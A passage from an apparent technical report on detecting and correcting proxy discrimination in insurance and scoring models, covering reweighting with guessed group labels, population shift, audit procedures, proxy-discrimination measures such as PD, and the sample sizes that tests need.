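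The overall error rate is a poor guide to how much of the correction survives. An insurer that labelled everyone in postcode +1 as group +1, and everyone in postcode −1 as group −1, would also be wrong for 20% of people. But each postcode would contain only one label, so no weights could balance the labels and the correction would remove nothing.

A more accurate guess can even make the correction less effective. Suppose labels based on surnames alone are wrong for 25% of people, and the correction using them removes 18% of the proxy inference. BISG would add the address, which gives odds of 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the surname, so the most likely group is always the majority group of the postcode. The error rate falls to 20%, but the correction no longer removes any of the proxy inference.

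### Using the probabilities instead

Firms can keep the probabilities and never assign anyone to a group. Weighting people by their probabilities does not help, at least in the portfolio with 80% accurate surnames, where it again gives 0.644. Firms can get the correct score by estimating how the claim rate changes with the probability of belonging to group +1. In postcode +1, people with one type of surname have a probability of 94% and a claim rate of 0.688, while people with the other type have a probability of 50% and a claim rate of 0.60. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.70 at a probability of 100% and 0.50 at 0%, which are the true rates of the two groups. Their average is the correct score of 0.60.

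Guessing residents' groups makes the score less precise. With 1,000 residents, its standard error is about 0.027, compared with 0.019 if the insurer knew everyone's group.

BIRDiE, a method for estimating differences between groups from BISG probabilities, relies on the same principle. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Dasanaike shows that this fails for women who took the surname of a husband of another race, because their politics differ from those of other women of their own race. As a result, BIRDiE estimated a gender gap in party preference among Asian voters that was nearly twice the actual gap. Using maiden names, or leaving out surnames that women share with their partners, removed much of this bias. An insurer would face the same bias if such women also had different claim rates.

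Guessed labels can also exaggerate a difference. Xin and colleagues gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the labels at random would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but with BIFSG labels it rose to $3.42. BIFSG labels depend partly on address, so they are more likely to mark people as Black in areas with many Black residents, and the assigned premiums also vary by area. Controlling for age, sex and local economic conditions did not remove the exaggeration.

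For the reweighting method, this matters most if the guess uses more detailed addresses than the score does. An aware model would then assign some of a particular street's risk to the protected attribute, and the correction would remove a real difference in risk.

Reward models have the same difficulty when a classifier has to label the dialect of each answer. In the earlier example, people preferred one dialect in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If the classifier swaps the two labels in a random 20% of comparisons, the recorded count falls to 530. Balancing the recorded counts then reduces the paired difference only from 0.20 to 0.13.

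### What the law allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act already allowed this, but the amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. An organisation may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate. It may not pass the data on, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

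European directives on race and sex also prohibit indirect discrimination in access to goods and services, unless the practice is objectively justified. The European Commission's guidelines on sex in insurance allow factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. This is close to the distinction between a postcode's own effect and its use to infer a protected attribute.

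The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally prohibits American creditors from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders must collect some of this information for monitoring, and any creditor may request it to self-test its compliance if answering is voluntary. The self-test exception does not obviously extend to training a scoring model.

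Federal credit law also no longer treats unequal effects as a violation. A rule issued on April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral policy that harms one group more than others (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, a law firm, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). Two civil rights and community groups sued to overturn it on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation that represents them). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

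Some states are doing the opposite. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the mortgage industry is challenging in court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits insurers from using outside data and predictive models that discriminate unfairly. Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft in March 2026. They expect such frameworks to rely on guessed race where insurers have no records of it.

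### Three ways a population can change

Even an insurer with perfect records fits its weights to one population and uses them on a later one. The resulting errors depend on which part of the population has changed and on whether the insurer stored the weights or a table of finished scores.

Suppose first that postcode +1 grows from 50% to 75% of the portfolio, while each postcode keeps its mix of groups and its claim rates. The weights still balance the groups within each postcode, and the scores of 0.60 and 0.40 still contain no proxy inference. But the total is now too low, because the average score is 0.55 and the average claim rate is 0.58. The errors canceled when half the customers paid 0.06 too little and half paid 0.06 too much, but now three quarters pay too little.

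The insurer could restore the total by using the new group shares, 65% and 35%, as the reference shares. The scores would become 0.63 and 0.43, so people in postcode −1 would pay more because of who had joined the portfolio outside their postcode.

If the relationship between postcode and group changes, the old weights can overcorrect. Suppose the share of group +1 in postcode +1 falls from 80% to 60%, while each group's claim rate stays the same. The old weights turn the shares of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.375 and 1.0, or 27% and 73% after rescaling. The average of D is then −0.45, the sensitivity is −0.045 and the score is 0.555. Without weights, the sensitivity would be 0.02 and the score 0.62. The old weights therefore make the price more than twice as sensitive as it would be with no correction, and in the opposite direction.

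A stored score table is unaffected, because the average of 0.70 and 0.50 is still 0.60. The error occurs only if someone applies the old weights to new records, for example when refitting a blind model every year.

Finally, the outcomes may change. If safer roads lower everyone's claim rate in postcode +1 by 0.05, the old weights still balance the groups and give the correct new score of 0.55, but the stored table still contains 0.60.

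| What changes | Old weights on new records | Stored score table |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Groups balanced, total wrong | No proxy inference, total wrong |
| How postcode relates to group | Sensitivity of −0.045, score of 0.555 | Still correct at 0.60 |
| How claims depend on postcode and group | Groups balanced, score up to date | Out of date |

The middle column assumes a straight line between the groups' predictions. If Φ is a derivative on the probability scale, a change in claim rates also changes Φ, so the old weights no longer give zero sensitivity.

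In practice, several population changes often happen at once, and the correction can cause some of them. At a price of 0.60 in postcode +1, members of group −1 pay 0.10 more than their expected claims, and members of group +1 pay 0.10 less. If a competitor attracts group −1, the insurer is left with the customers who have higher expected claims. A reward model changes its own population in a similar way, because the policy it trains writes different answers from those that people compared.

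### A bound on the error from old weights

The size of the error has a limit that depends on how far the weighted population has moved. Let Q be the weighted distribution when the insurer fitted the weights, and Q′ the distribution that the same weights produce in the new population. Let f be any quantity that always lies between −B and B. Then

|E_Q′[f] − E_Q[f]| = |Σ_i (q′_i − q_i) f_i| ≤ B Σ_i |q′_i − q_i| ≤ B √(2 KL(Q′‖Q))

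The first inequality replaces every f_i with its largest possible size. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total difference between two distributions using their KL divergence.

Setting f = Φ bounds the sensitivity, because the average of Φ under Q was zero. In postcode +1, Φ is 0.1 or −0.1, so B = 0.1. The weighted shares move from 50/50 to 27/73, a KL divergence of 0.107, so the bound is 0.1 × √0.214 = 0.046. The actual error is 0.045. The same bound applies to the score if f measures how far the aware model's prediction is from 0.60.

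The divergence has to be between the weighted distributions, because large weights can turn a small change in the raw population into a large one. If 99% of a postcode belongs to group +1, members of the other group have a weight of 50. If the share then fell to 98%, the old weights would give a sensitivity of −0.034. A bound calculated from the unweighted shares would be 0.009, which is too low.

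An insurer that knows everyone's current group can calculate the new sensitivity directly, so the bound is more useful for planning. To keep the sensitivity within 0.01 when B = 0.1, the divergence must stay below 0.005. In postcode +1, the share of group +1 can then vary between about 77% and 83% before the insurer needs new weights.

The bound also assumes that f itself has not changed. If the aware model is out of date, its error comes on top.

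### Experiments on fairness in new settings

Nobody seems to have tested minimum-relative-entropy weights on a population that later changed. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals often use models trained elsewhere. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff and colleagues studied models for skin conditions and for electronic health records, using conditional independence tests to find which parts of the distribution had changed between sites. Several parts had changed at once, a more complex pattern than much of the literature assumes, so a remedy designed for one kind of change can fail.

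Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported a related result in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), which tested models in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including on six chest X-ray datasets from different countries. Correcting a model's use of demographic information closed the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new sites. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to be fairer there. Similarly, the portfolio's old weights fail when the local link between postcode and group changes, because they depend on it, while the table based on fixed shares still works. The medical studies measured gaps in error rates, however, and a model can have equal error rates and still use proxy inference.

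A more recent and harder benchmark, *Face4FairShifts* (2025), contains face images from several visual domains. Its images differ more between domains than those in earlier face datasets, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. One of its comparisons of fairness methods pools the domains to exclude the effect of these differences, so that comparison doesn't test whether fairness carries over to a new domain.

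Labelling errors also depend on the population. In the 2026 work on guessed race, Dasanaike found that BIFSG was 2.5 percentage points less accurate for Hispanic women than for Hispanic men among voters aged 18 to 25, and 9.7 points less accurate among those aged 36 to 50. An insurer's labels could therefore get worse as its customers grew older, even if its method stayed the same.

### Weights that allow for change

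An insurer that expects its population to change can choose weights that work tolerably well across a range of populations. Suppose the share of group +1 in postcode +1 could be anywhere between 60% and 80%. The ordinary weights give group −1 four times the weight of group +1, which is ideal at 80% but gives a sensitivity of −0.045 at 60%. The ratio that minimizes the largest absolute sensitivity over the range is √6 (about 2.45), the geometric mean of the odds at 60% and 80%. With this ratio, the sensitivity stays between −0.024 and 0.024.

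This halves the worst error, but the price is no longer insensitive in the insurer's current population. At 80%, the score is 0.624, so 40% of the proxy inference remains. A wider range would leave more. An insurer that knew nothing about the share and was equally uncertain in both directions would end up with equal weights and no correction.

Averaging the aware model over fixed shares guards better against changes in who lives where, but the aware model still has to be up to date.

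Otherwise the insurer has to re-estimate the weights periodically, which requires new data on group membership. If it learned which group each of 100 residents of postcode +1 belonged to after the share had fallen to 60%, sampling error would give the new sensitivity a standard error of about 0.010, much smaller than the error of 0.045 from the old weights. But if the share had moved only from 80% to 79%, the old weights would leave a sensitivity of −0.003, while new weights based on 100 people would typically be off by 0.012. Frequent updates from small samples can therefore increase the error, especially in a model with many combinations of features and few people in each.

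Guessed attributes make the weights harder to update. *STRATA* points out that BISG relies on static census distributions. An insurer that took each postcode's group shares from the last census would calculate the same weights of 0.625 and 2.5 every year and conclude that nothing had changed.

Under the European deletion rule, an organisation that has to delete ethnicity data once it has corrected a bias would have to collect the data again to update the correction two years later. American lenders outside the mortgage market mostly can't collect such data. A correction that needs regular information on group membership is hard for either kind of firm to maintain. Fixed reference shares have a practical advantage for them, because only the aware model then needs that information.

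## Testing a score that is said to be insensitive

A sensitivity of zero can mean that a correction worked, or that the model never received the protected attribute, D, and there was nothing to correct. An auditor can tell which by checking how the developer built the score before looking at any results. The auditor first checks whether the model received D, then how the developer coded D, which averages the weights preserve, and how many people the weights are based on. The auditor then checks the sensitivity, and last, how the score behaves in the unweighted population.

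### How the developer built the score

To test whether the model uses D, the auditor can switch D in real records and leave everything else unchanged. If the predictions never change, the model doesn't use D and every weight is exactly 1. A decision tree that uses D can also produce weights of 1, but its predictions change when D is switched.

An unchanged prediction could also mean that D has no effect on the outcome. Testing the procedure on data with a known effect can settle this. Abootalebi and colleagues ran this kind of stress test on car insurance records. They kept the drivers' ages, redrew their genders so that gender depended about ten times more steeply on age, simulated new claims and refitted all the models. Their measure of proxy inference rose about tenfold, as it should have. A procedure that still gives zero on such data doesn't work, and one that recovers only half of a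 known effect has probably shrunk the coefficient of D.

Outsiders often can't run these checks. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that developers commonly protect their models and training data as trade secrets.

The next check is to repeat the correction with different codes for D, for example with the two groups swapped or with codes centred on the population average. If the scores change, the result depends on the codes. In the fictitious portfolio, coding group −1 as 0 lowers the average score from 0.50 to 0.40.

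Taking the derivative on the wrong scale is harder to spot. To detect it, the auditor can resample the records so that every postcode has the same mix of groups, which leaves no proxy inference to remove. If the correction still changes the scores, it is distorting them. In the earlier logistic example, the wrong-scale correction would raise the score in postcode +1 from 0.690 to 0.768.

The auditor should then compare the average score with the average outcome, both overall and for each x. If the weights had to preserve the expected outcome at every x, the scores still match the blind ones, 0.66 and 0.34, even if the weights are far from 1. Without that constraint, the score in each postcode differs from its claim rate by 0.06. An insurer therefore can't both remove proxy inference and have every postcode cover its own claims, unless there was no proxy inference to begin with.

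### Checking the weights

An effective sample size for the whole dataset can hide a few values of x where very few people carry much of the weight. Suppose 90% of customers live in postcodes with an 80-to-20 mix of groups and 10% live in postcodes with a 99-to-1 mix. The effective sample size is 25% of the actual one overall but only 4% in the 99-to-1 postcodes, so the scores there will vary widely when the auditor refits the model to resampled data.

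The sensitivity also needs checking at each x. Before correction, it is 0.06 in one postcode and −0.06 in the other. These average to zero, so a developer who reports only the average could present an uncorrected score as insensitive.

With the weights applied, the sensitivity should be zero at every x in the data used to fit them. If it isn't, the solver may have stopped early, or there may be no solution. Miao and Pesenti rejected simulation runs that did not converge, which is reasonable in an illustration. In an audit, the rejected cases matter because they may be the customers whose features identify their group almost perfectly. The auditor should then apply the same weights to recent records. A sensitivity of the opposite sign there means that the old weights now overcorrect.

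### Results on reweighted data

Once the weights balance the groups within each postcode, any score based on postcode alone has the same weighted average in both groups. This is true even of a rule that scores everyone in postcode +1 as 1 and everyone in postcode −1 as 0. Its group gap is 0.60 in the actual population and zero after weighting.

A fairness result on reweighted data doesn't show whether the deployed score is fair, because the score is applied to customers without those weights. The auditor therefore has to measure the group gap and the proxy inference in the unweighted population.

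The group gap is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In the portfolio, a gap of 0.192 means that the correction changed nothing, and a gap of 0.12 is consistent with removing all the proxy inference. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable is a separate dispute. In American employment law, as Cen and colleagues explain, showing a statistical disparity is only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact case. The employer can answer that the practice serves a business need, and the claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

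### Direct and proxy effects

Abootalebi and colleagues measure proxy inference by splitting the blind price's response to a permitted feature into two parts. They write the price with the features entering twice:

ν(x,x′) = Σ_d h(x,d) · P(D=d | X=x′)

The first argument of ν, x, determines the expected claims of each group, and the second, x′, determines the guess about group membership. Setting x′ = x gives the blind price. The direct effect of a feature is the slope of ν when only x changes, and the proxy effect is the slope when only x′ changes. These slopes add up to the slope of the blind price.

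If D has two values, 0 and 1, the proxy effect of feature i is

PE_i(x) = ∂P(D=1|x)/∂x_i · [h(x,1) − h(x,0)]

It is zero if the feature reveals nothing more about D, or if the two groups have the same expected claims.

Postcode is a category, so sensitivity to it in the fictitious portfolio is measured by a finite change instead of a slope. Moving from postcode −1 to postcode +1 raises the blind score by 0.32. The share of group +1 rises by 0.6 and the groups' claim rates differ by 0.20, so the proxy effect is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The remaining 0.20 is the direct effect. When the difference between the groups also varies with x, the split depends on which of the two effects is calculated first. Abootalebi and colleagues avoid choosing an arbitrary order by converting the categories into continuous coordinates, moving gradually from one profile to the other and adding up both effects along the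 way.

The method was applied to two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. One contains 100,000 motor policies. Women's expected claims for material damage were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women. Age therefore had a small positive proxy effect on the blind price. At the portfolio's average share of women, the reported coefficients imply that this effect raises the price by about 0.09% per year of age. The direct effect of age was much larger.

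The other dataset covers 172,559 policies from an undisclosed line of business. Women had a 7.7% higher expected claim frequency, and eleven categorical features predicted gender with 58% accuracy. Abootalebi and colleagues changed one feature at a time for 1,000 policyholders. In absolute value, the median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. The proxy effect exceeded 1.11% in only 5% of cases.

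One category in these data reduced expected claims directly but also made the policyholder more likely to be a woman, which raised the price. When the two effects have opposite signs, the total response can be small even if the proxy effect is comparatively large. For the motor data, Abootalebi and colleagues therefore suggest looking more closely at customers for whom the proxy effect is more than 20% of the direct effect and the price changes by more than 1% per year of age. The second condition excludes cases where the proxy share is high only because the price barely responds to age.

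The direct effect still depends partly on inference about D, because it averages the two groups' slopes, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group. Suppose smoking raises men's claims more than women's, and occupation predicts sex but smoking does not. The proxy effect of smoking is then zero, yet smoking still raises the price more in a mostly male occupation than in a mostly female one. An auditor who looked only at the proxy effect of smoking would miss this.

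### Proxy inference as a share of price variation

This decomposition applies to a blind price whose components are known. Lindholm and colleagues, in their 2026 work on sensitivity-based measures, provide a test for any price π(x), even one from an undisclosed formula. The auditor still needs an aware model of the claims. They count a price as free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

c + Σ_d v_d h(x,d)

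where the constant c and the weights v_d are the same for every x, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. This includes discrimination-free prices, flat prices and mixtures of the two. The measure, PD, is the mean squared difference between π and the nearest price of this form, divided by the variance of π.

In the fictitious portfolio, the blind score is 0.5 + 0.16x and the nearest such price is 0.5 + 0.1x. They differ by 0.06x, so PD is (0.06/0.16)², or about 0.14.

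Lindholm and colleagues pair PD with an existing measure, UF, which is the share of the price's variance explained by differences between group averages. UF is 0.36 for every score in the portfolio that varies with postcode alone, so it stays the same when the group gap falls from 0.192 to 0.12. Adding a constant to a price or multiplying it by a positive number never changes UF, and Lindholm and colleagues state that the same is true of PD.

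The paper's own example contradicts this, because PD is 1/4 for the price 1/2 + 2X and 4/9 for the price 3X, which is the first price multiplied by 1.5 and then reduced by 0.75. The property fails because the weights v_d cannot add up to more than 1. An auditor should therefore remove any proportional profit margin before calculating PD. Adding 20% to the discrimination-free prices of 0.60 and 0.40 would raise PD from zero to 0.028, even though the margin involves no guess about anyone's group.

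Lindholm and colleagues tested the measures on a motor insurance portfolio with 165,511 policy-years, 41,608 claims and five ethnic groups. One group had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the others.

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.089 | 0.0092 |
| Blind | 0.064 | 0.0028 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.053 | 0 |

PD is a ratio of squared amounts, so a value as small as 0.0028 can correspond to a larger difference in prices. Its square root is 0.053, which means the typical difference from the nearest acceptable price is about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The effect was concentrated among young drivers in the group with the most claims. For some policyholders, the difference reached 0.06 claims a year, compared with a portfolio average of 0.25. The standard errors were tiny, but they probably leave out the uncertainty in the fitted models whose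 predictions were used in the calculation.

To find the source, Lindholm and colleagues divided PD among the features using Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could be added. The main contributor was an undisclosed feature with five levels. One of its levels applied to 17% of the group with the most claims and to less than 2% of every other group. Two features had negative values. These must come from the approximation, because adding a feature can never reduce the variance explained, so exact Shapley values for this measure can't be negative. Lindholm and colleagues instead interpret them as a sign that the two features reduce proxy discrimination.

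### Measuring the effect in dollars

Insurers and regulators may find a dollar amount more useful than a share of variance. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, compare a customer's price with five benchmarks. Three are already familiar: the aware model's prediction, the blind price and the discrimination-free price, which they confusingly call the "aware premium". The other two are the "corrective" premium, which uses D to give every group the same distribution of premiums, and the "hyperaware" premium, which is the best approximation of the corrective premium without D.

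They define a customer's proxy vulnerability as the blind price minus the discrimination-free price, which is 0.06 in postcode +1 and −0.06 in postcode −1. For a price already in use, they calculate an implied propensity, the share of group 1 that would make the price an average of the two groups' expected claims:

[π(x) − h(x,0)] / [h(x,1) − h(x,0)]

If the implied share follows the actual share of group 1 at each x, the price contains proxy inference. A profit margin distorts this measure too, so it has to be removed first.

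Côté and colleagues applied the toolbox to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with a low credit score as the protected attribute. Average proxy vulnerability was close to zero overall, but it was $7.85 a year for people with low credit scores and −$4.84 for everyone else. They then used a decision tree to find the customers most affected. The most affected group was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, who made up 1.6% of the portfolio. These drivers would pay $68 more under the blind price than under the discrimination-free price. About 18% of them did not have a low credit score, but would pay $63 more because they resembled people who did.

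This group's claims averaged $540, its blind price averaged $536 and its discrimination-free price averaged $468. The $68 difference between the two prices is therefore not an overcharge relative to what the group costs to insure. Removing the proxy inference would make other customers pay part of these drivers' claims.

The distance between the two groups' premium distributions was about $117 for the aware model, $63 for the blind price and $50 for the discrimination-free price. The hyperaware premium is meant to bring the groups' premiums together, but its distance was also $50. The corrective premium, which uses D directly, reduced the distance to about $1. These estimates assume that the insurer knows everyone's credit score, and Côté and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the uncertainty in the benchmarks.

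### The running example compared

The table shows these measures for the fictitious portfolio. All group gaps are for the unweighted population. The implied share is the share of group +1 in postcode +1 that would produce the score.

| Score | Postcode +1 | Postcode −1 | Group gap | PD | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, group +1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 (between groups) | 0.31 | – |
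| Aware, group −1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | as above | as above | – |
| Blind | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.192 | 0.14 | 80% |
| Reweighted at prediction time, with mean constraint | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.192 | 0.14 | 80% |
| Reweighted at prediction time, without mean constraint | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 50% |
| Blind model refitted with the same weights, without mean constraint | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 50% |
| Blind model refitted with Kamiran and Calders's weights | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.086 | 0 | 36% |

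The aware model's PD also includes its direct use of D. The last row has the smallest gap and a PD of zero, but its implied share of 36% is below group +1's 50% share of the portfolio, which suggests that the weights overcorrected. PD is still zero because the score is also a mixture of the discrimination-free price and a flat price, and Lindholm and colleagues' definition allows such mixtures.

### How many cases a test needs

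An insurer that knows everyone's group can calculate exactly the gap in average scores among its current customers. Sampling error matters when the insurer knows the group of only some customers, or when the test compares outcomes or decisions and has to hold for future customers too.

Suppose a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level. With groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each group is

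n = 7.85 × 2σ² / 0.02²

where σ² is the variance within each group and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the detection rate.

| What the test compares | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Average scores that vary as much as the blind scores | 640 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes with a rate near 10% | 3,500 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes with a rate near 50% | 9,800 |
| The same, with a random 20% of group labels wrong | 27,000 |

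Testing scores takes fewer cases than testing outcomes because scores vary less from person to person. Wrong labels increase the number of cases needed because they shrink the measured gap from 0.02 to 0.012. With outcome rates near 50%, the test needs at least 4,900 people from the smaller group, however many come from the other group. If the data are weighted, the auditor should divide the required number by the effective fraction, so 9,800 becomes about 15,300 at 64%.

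Finding no significant gap does not show that the gap is small. With 1,000 people per group and outcome rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 0.044, so a measured gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of 0.04. Showing that a gap is below 0.02 takes about 10,700 people per group, even if the true gap is zero.

Proxy inference is harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of how the groups differ at the same x. Detecting proxy inference of 0.02 in postcode +1 would take about 2,700 residents of that postcode, assuming the insurer knows what share of the postcode's residents belongs to each group. If 99% of them belonged to group +1, it would take about 119,000 residents.

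Even a large portfolio can have too few records from its smallest groups to test a score reliably. In Lindholm and colleagues' motor data, the smallest ethnic group had 3,925 policy-years and the largest had 112,667. If claims vary about as much as simple random counts would, a test would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in claim frequency between these two groups. Dividing the data further by age or postcode lowers that chance and produces more false alarms, so an auditor who uses a decision tree to find the worst-affected customers should measure the effect again on records the tree has not used.
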